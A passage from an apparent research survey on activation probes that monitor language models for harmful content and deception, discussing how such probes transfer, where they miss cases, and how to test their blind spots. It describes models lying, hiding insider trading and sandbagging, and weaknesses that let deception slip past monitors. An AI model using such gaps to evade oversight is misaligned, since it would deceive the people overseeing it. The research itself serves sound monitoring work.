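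Thresholds carried over less well. On the reasoning models, the same probes flagged 38–68% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, up from 29–42%.

A probe cannot be moved directly between models that companies trained independently, because the models' activations have different lengths and directions. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) solves this problem by describing each text through the angles between its activations and those of a fixed set of examples. Bakker and Louizos calculated each angle from the cosine similarity of the activations, taking all layers together, so nobody has to choose a layer. With 600 examples, a model of any size produces a list of 600 angles for each text, and a probe trained on one model's lists can read another's.

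Bakker and Louizos trained such probes to predict whether Llama Guard, a model that labels content as safe or unsafe, would call a reply unsafe. On the dataset Toxic-chat, the AUC was 0.875 on the model used for training and 0.836 on a different one, so the probe kept 90% of its advantage over chance. On BeaverTails, the AUC fell from 0.949 to 0.864, so it kept 81%. For these tests, they chose the probe that transferred best among the other models. Some probes also failed on a new model even though a probe trained on that model could read the property well.

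Successful transfer of a probe between models supports the premise of stability, because it means the models organize the relevant information in similar ways. But it is weak evidence of whether that information is about harm or alarming vocabulary. A text-only classifier would transfer perfectly because it doesn't depend on the model at all.

### From one kind of lie to another

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published an influential deception probe in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The model is told to act as either an honest or a deceptive person, and the same factual statement follows each instruction. The probe learns to distinguish the two cases from the model's activations on the statement, excluding the last five tokens. In one example, this leaves only "The blue whale is the", which ends before the words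 that make the statement true or false.

This design removes differences in the wording of the reply, but the wording of the instruction still reveals the label, so strictly speaking the probe learns which instruction the model received. It nevertheless reached AUCs above 0.96 in scenarios where models concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test. The original paper also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with 1% false alarms. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%.

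Natarajan and colleagues later tested probes on ten datasets covering more kinds of deception, using a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. The probe trained with the original instructions had an average AUC of 0.689. They then tried 57 other pairs of instructions, some about specific kinds of deception such as bluffing or concealment. The best single pair averaged 0.721, and choosing the best specific pair for each dataset gave 0.797. On questions that pushed the model to contradict facts it could otherwise state correctly, the original probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing. A probe trained with instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697.

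Choosing the best of many probes after seeing the results makes matched probes look better than they are. However, probes trained on each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained enough information to separate honest from deceptive replies, though some of that information may have been specific to each dataset.

A lie-detecting probe that works on new topics may still fail on new kinds of lie. *Rift* (2026) reports that, in a small model, a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies about science and history from honest answers. But all the lies followed the same template, so the probe may have learned to detect the template rather than dishonesty.

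Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, tested probes on different kinds of lies from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that models produced themselves, for instance to hide insider trading or to win a game. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes averaged an AUC of 0.983 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.732 on the others, and they scored below chance in a fifth of the tests on other datasets. Training on all but one dataset raised the average AUC on the remaining one to 0.850. None of the six detectors they compared caught half the lies in any of four models when the threshold was set to flag 1% of each dataset's honest answers.

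So more varied training data helps, which suggests that different lies have something in common. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) supports this. Probes trained on any of five types of truth worked on the other four but missed sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the types, including sycophancy, did well on every one. The lies may share a direction, but the probe could also be adding up several unrelated cues. Probes transferred better between sycophancy and the other types in base models than in chat models, so training a model to be an assistant may make these representations less alike.

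Lies that a model learned in training are harder still to detect. Cooney and colleagues trained models to hold a secret, such as a belief that the user is female, and to deny it when asked. They kept only cases in which the model's written reasoning revealed the belief. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a probe's accuracy on lies and on honest answers. The median for Goldowsky-Dill's probe was 0.85 on lies requested by a prompt and 0.52 on the trained ones. Its AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the problem was again the threshold. The probe also did poorly when a prompt told ordinary models to keep the secret about gender, which suggests that the kind of lie matters as well as the training.

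### Lying or following instructions?

Many deception probes learn from examples in which the model is instructed to lie. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested whether such probes respond to falsehood or to the instruction. They had models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. In the first test, each answer followed the instruction that had produced it. In the second, the true and false answers both followed the instruction to play the flat-earther, so a probe could no longer use the instruction to tell them apart.

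A third test compared true answers that disobeyed an instruction with false answers that obeyed it. The model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer was in round brackets, "(13)", and the wrong one was in square brackets, "[11]". The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B. An AUC below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones.

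| Probe | Instruction differs | Same instruction | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Cooney, follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance in the third test, and the exception had ranked the answers the wrong way round in the first test. The new probe's training data included questions that the model had been told to answer wrongly, each paired with both the true and the false answer, so whether an answer followed instructions no longer indicated whether it was true. The researchers designed the data to remove that cue, so the new probe's perfect score in the third test is unsurprising. Its improvement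 with the flat-earther and similar characters is more informative, because the training data contained no such characters.

The results for role-play depend partly on the definition of deception. Von Klinski and colleagues count any statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model would say as a normal assistant. Ana would agree that a flat-earther's answer is deceptive, but Ben and Chloe would not, so a probe built to Ben's or Chloe's definition should not flag it. But neither definition explains why a probe should respond more strongly to "[11]" than to "(13)".

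Removing known cues may not be enough. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar tests, but scored 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same role-play instruction.

### When the words are identical

The most direct way to separate a concept from its vocabulary is to compare cases with the same wording. In one part of Liars' Bench, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions that they can answer. Nearly all of Llama's lies there are denials, so a rule that flags every denial reaches an AUC of 0.916 without using any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only replies that consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest.

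They first tested directions they had built by subtracting the average activation of honest characters from that of deceptive ones. The best of these transferred between datasets much better than ordinary probes, with an average AUC of 0.916 against 0.732. But on the identical replies, the three main directions scored 0.71–0.72, within the range of random directions (up to 0.733).

The researchers then built a direction from questions whose answers the model knew and questions that nobody could answer, each followed by the same scripted denial. This direction scored 0.793. It also beat random directions in Mistral and, narrowly, in Qwen, but not in Gemma, where only 34 lies were available. This is modest evidence that a probe can read whether a model knows an answer. However, the lies and the honest denials respond to different questions, so the direction may partly reflect what kind of question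 the user asked.

Agents offer a stricter comparison, because the same action can be safe or unsafe depending on the tool. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) used pairs of records whose messages and final action were identical. The records differed only in the tool description, which lacked some information in the unsafe version. Three guard models of the same kind as Llama Guard did no better than chance on these pairs. A direction in the guards' own activations ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly, and in general-purpose models a direction ranked up to 98% correctly.

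To check whether the direction simply detected missing text, the researchers removed the same kind of information from the description of a tool that the agent never used. The direction then did little better than chance. It seems to depend on how the description relates to the agent's action, which no list of alarming words could capture. The direction was also almost perpendicular to the one for harmful content, so a probe for "unsafe" behaviour trained only on harmful content would largely miss unsafe uses of tools.

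Jiao and Anderson then trained probes on six benchmarks for agents. They measured macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and gives the safe and unsafe classes equal weight:

| | All benchmarks in training | Tested benchmark left out |
|---|---|---|
| Best guard model | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| Linear probe | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| Readout combining several layers | 86.2 | 65.7 |

The guard model had not trained on these benchmarks, so the right-hand column is the fairer comparison. The probes still outperformed it there, but by a much smaller margin. Combining layers improved the results in both columns. Averaging several probes helped nearly as much when all the benchmarks were in training (85.4), so the gain may not come specifically from using more layers.

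The linear probe's score fell the most on TraceSafe, the benchmark that had supplied the pairs with identical messages. It was 77.5 when the probe's training included TraceSafe and 41.7 when it didn't. The model's activations contained the distinction between safe and unsafe uses of a tool, but a probe trained on other benchmarks mostly failed to detect it.

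## How can one test whether a probe misses some uses of a concept?

Testing Jiao and Anderson's probe on a benchmark left out of training revealed its gaps. Misses are harder to notice within a single test set, where a probe can do well on average and still fail on one kind of wording. Researchers have several ways to check a probe, but they designed most of these checks to answer other questions.

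### Can the probe memorize words?

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that a probe for word classes could simply learn that "walk" goes with the label "verb". Such a probe would look accurate on familiar words and might miss verbs that were not in its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve by memorizing. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 grammatical labels at random, so that "walk" might count as a preposition wherever it occurred. They trained a second probe on these labels and computed

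selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so its high accuracy on the real labels is much weaker evidence about the activations.

The random-label score also depends on the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that the score dropped substantially when the researchers gave the model random weights. Low selectivity may therefore mean only that a layer makes individual words easy to identify.

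Control tasks have a more serious limitation for finding missed uses, because they can't show whether a probe handles both uses of a word. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task would treat "love" as always a noun or always a verb. High selectivity also doesn't rule out other shortcuts, such as a deception probe that responds to an instruction to lie.

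### Examples that differ only in the concept

Another approach is to write training examples that differ in the concept and as little else as possible. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) call this delineation in *What are They Thinking?* and tried it for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They first defined each concept. GPT-4o then imitated the structure of sentences from old books, once with the concept and once without it. One pair for ambition contained "I aim to reach a million followers this year" and "I need the followers to see this". GPT-4o also labelled the results, and the researchers kept only pairs with opposite labels.

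In Llama 3 8B, probes for ambition that read the last token were 91–92% accurate in the middle and last layers. But a probe that read only the average of the input vectors, before the first layer had processed them, was 87% accurate. That average contains no information about word order or context, so this probe works much like a text-only baseline. One could therefore predict most of the labels from the vocabulary alone, even though the sentences in each pair had similar structures.

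The researchers also trained probes on random labels and tested them on the correct ones, where accuracy fell to about 50%. This is weak evidence that the original probes had not memorized anything, because random labels contain no information about the correct answers. Hewitt and Liang avoided this problem by testing the probe trained on random labels against random labels too.

Abdelwahab and colleagues then followed each concept through 50 stories of 32 sentences, in which it appeared only in two sentences that linked the paragraphs. On average, the probe's output rose above 50% in those sentences and fell below it elsewhere. The researchers take this as evidence against simple word counting because the pattern disappeared when they averaged the activations over the whole story so far. But a program that looked for ambitious words in each sentence separately could produce the same pattern.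 Averaging over 50 stories also hides how many of the 100 linking sentences the probe missed.

Delineation settles which definition the labels follow, something Ana, Ben and Chloe never did for "deceptive", but it doesn't guarantee varied examples. The same model wrote the training and test sentences, so if it rarely expressed ambition through idioms, the test would not reveal that the probe misses them.

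### Removing the information

Deleting information from a model's activations can show whether the model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a probe on BERT, deleted the directions the probe used, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing. Removing detailed word classes this way reduced BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94% to 12%, while removing equally many random directions reduced it to 56%. Probes could also identify the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, but removing that information left BERT's predictions as accurate as before.

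Repeated deletion can remove too much. When Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment on word classes in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, accuracy fell further after random deletions (to 5%) than after targeted ones (to 15%). They got a clearer result by deleting, for each class, only the difference between its average activation and the average for all other classes. This took 45 deletions instead of 765, and accuracy fell to 65%, compared with 94% after random deletions.

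Deleting only the probe's own direction can remove too little. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives the example of an activation that stores the same value y twice:

h = (y, y)

Suppose a model stores two copies of the same information as a pair of numbers, (x, y). A probe that reads x has the direction (1, 0). Deleting that direction leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read y. This deletion changes the model's behaviour if the model relies on x but not if it relies on y, although the information remains in both cases. The difference between the class averages points along (1, 1), so deleting that direction removes both copies.

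In small models that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, deleting the probe's direction reduced the models' accuracy by close to a third, yet a new probe could read the depth as well as before. Jiang therefore recommends training a new probe after every deletion to check that the information is gone.

Later layers may also compensate for a deletion. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) describes a model in which probes could distinguish harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly at layer 8. Deleting the direction at that layer affected refusals about one-seventieth as much as deleting it at layer 16. Deleting it at all of layers 8 to 15 had 85% of the layer 16 effect, but much of that may come from layer 15, which has a large effect by itself.

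Even a careful deletion shows only whether the information matters across the test cases as a whole. The cases where the behaviour persists after the deletion may be more useful for finding what a probe misses. In an experiment in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), 21 of 50 replies went off course. Deleting a random direction left 19 such replies, while deleting the direction being tested left 9. Those 9 replies went off course without the direction, so they would be a good place to look for uses that a probe on that direction misses.

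### Miss rates for different kinds of wording

The evidence on people and models suggests where a probe's misses might cluster: in frequent or predictable expressions, words that the tokenizer splits, idioms, and some senses of a word. One could sort test cases by these features and report the miss rate for each group. This is a proposal, and nobody appears to have applied it in full to a safety probe. For the deception probe on the sales assistant, the cases might include false claims such as these:

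| Feature | One group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | "only two left at this price" | "just a pair remaining for this amount" |
| Predictability | "no strings attached" | "no conditions attached" |
| Number of tokens | "we garuantee it" | "we guarantee it" |
| Idiomatic or literal | "it won't cost an arm and a leg" | "it won't cost much" |
| Word sense | "the car is clean" (free of debts) | "the car is clean" (washed) |

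Apart from the last pair, both versions make roughly the same claim, so a difference in miss rates would probably come from the wording.

Suppose a test set contains 900 ordinary phrasings, of which the probe catches 95%, and 100 fixed expressions, of which it catches 50%. It catches 855 + 50 = 905 of the 1,000 cases, or 90.5%. This overall rate hides the probe's weakness on fixed expressions, which make up a tenth of the cases but more than half of the misses (50 of 95). If half of the assistant's actual lies were fixed expressions, the probe would catch only 72.5% of the lies.

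Researchers have already published parts of such a test. Natarajan and colleagues reported results for each dataset separately. Their original probe did worse than guessing on one dataset but reached an AUC of 0.984 on another. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) gives miss rates with margins of error for different types of failure. In one set of results, the probe missed 72% of failures due to a capability gap and 49% of near misses.

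Von Klinski and colleagues ran the closest published test of predictability. They showed a model examples in which a scoring rule rewarded wrong answers, which made a false answer more likely than the true one. The AUCs of earlier probes ranged from 0.399 to 1. The test varied how predictable an answer was in its context, but did not vary whether the answer contained a fixed expression.

A probe could miss either rare or frequent uses of a concept. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that probes for words and their grammatical forms were accurate on frequent words and made most of their errors on rare ones, whereas the probe for "up" scored lower in frequent phrases. Frequent words may give a probe more examples to learn from. The "up" probe did not have this advantage because its training data contained no verb phrases. Rare facts may also be harder to read linearly. In *On Linear Representations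 and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), OLMo-7B answered 84% of questions about the names of constellations correctly, but interventions that treated the relation as linear succeeded in 44% of cases. The names and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average in the training data.

To find out why a probe does poorly on one group of uses, such as fixed expressions, one could train a new probe on half of that group and test it on the other half. If the new probe succeeds, the activations contain the information and the original probe missed it. If it fails, the model might represent the information nonlinearly, at another position, or not at all. Every group should also include honest cases, because lowering the probe's threshold could reduce misses on fixed expressions but raise false alarms.

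### How many cases are enough?

The number of cases needed to estimate a rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, is approximately

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

For a rate of 50% and a margin of ten points, this gives 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 cases. With ten cases, the margin would be about 31 points. A margin of five points would require about 384 cases.

The formula assumes the cases are independent. Ninety-six sentences containing "only two left at this price" show how the probe handles that one expression, so a test of fixed expressions needs many different ones. Splitting the cases in two by each of the five features produces 32 combinations, which would need about 3,100 cases at 96 each. A statistical model that estimates the effects of all the features together, like the one Houghton and colleagues used for "up", would need fewer cases. When researchers compare many groups,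 some will look weak by chance, so they should retest those groups with new cases.

Running a probe takes little compute, but labelling the cases takes work. Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 replies, and one of the researchers checked the answers by hand. Abdelwahab and colleagues needed 360 to 600 hand-labelled examples per concept to check GPT-4o's labels. They required 90% accuracy from those labels, so some of a probe's apparent misses could be labelling errors.

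Even large collections may have too few cases of the right kind. *Telling FIBS* (2026) introduces 163,016 transcripts labelled by whether they contain knowing falsehoods, but most are artificial and other models wrote nearly all of them, so they don't show how the tested model would phrase its own lies. Counting how often expressions occur is also difficult, because it requires the model's training text or a good substitute.

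### When nobody knows the right label

A linguist can usually supply the right label for word classes. Deception is harder to label because it depends on what the model believes and intends. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve a goal. A stick insect misleads predators without intending to, and a model may likewise produce a false sentence as a learned response. The model may also be playing a role, or the prompt may have changed what it believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise.

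This problem is worst for fixed expressions. Suppose the sales assistant is told that 200 laptops are in stock and writes "only two left at this price". The claim contradicts its instructions, but that doesn't establish intent. Smith and colleagues recommend changing the situation to see whether the behaviour changes. If the assistant wrote the sentence regardless of the stock level and what the customer already knew, it would probably be repeating a learned phrase. A low score would then be a miss if the probe is meant to detect known falsehoods, but could be correct if the probe is meant to detect intent.

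Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by using cases where the model states its intention in its written reasoning. But if they label every other case as honest, a probe could miss all the deception that the model doesn't write about and still get a perfect score. Cooney and colleagues describe a related circularity. To confirm that a model is lying, researchers need evidence of what it believes, so they can test detectors only on lies that are detectable in at least some setting. The miss rate for other lies remains unknown.

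### Do different methods miss the same cases?

A company could combine a probe with a J-lens word list and a full-sentence description of the activation. If each method independently missed half of the fixed expressions, the three together would miss only one in eight, but if they all missed the same half, the second and third methods would add nothing.

Similar methods seem to fail together. Goldowsky-Dill's probe and two other detectors all did badly on the lies Cooney and colleagues trained into models. The median balanced accuracy of a second probe fell from above 0.8 to 0.65, and that of a classifier based on output probabilities fell to 0.50. A language model that read the written reasoning still scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen lies that were visible in it.

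Adding more probes of the same activation helps only if they read different directions. Lee and Kondor call the directions that every probe in a set ignores the probe-invisible subspace. For linear probes with weights w₁ to w_k, it contains every direction v for which

w₁·v = w₂·v = … = w_k·v = 0

Ten linear probes on an activation of 4,096 numbers leave at least 4,086 independent directions that none of them can detect. Most of these directions may not affect the model's output.

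Methods that produce word lists or sentence descriptions are less similar to probes. In the experiment with imagined Python code, for example, the J-lens responded and the probe barely did. All three methods could still fail if they read a position where the model had not yet assembled the relevant word.

One can measure how much two methods' misses overlap by recording which methods miss each case. Suppose a probe misses 50 of 100 fixed expressions and the J-lens misses 40. If their misses were independent, about 20 expressions would be missed by both. If 38 are missed by both, the J-lens catches only 12 of the probe's 50 misses, even though it catches 60 of the 100 expressions overall.
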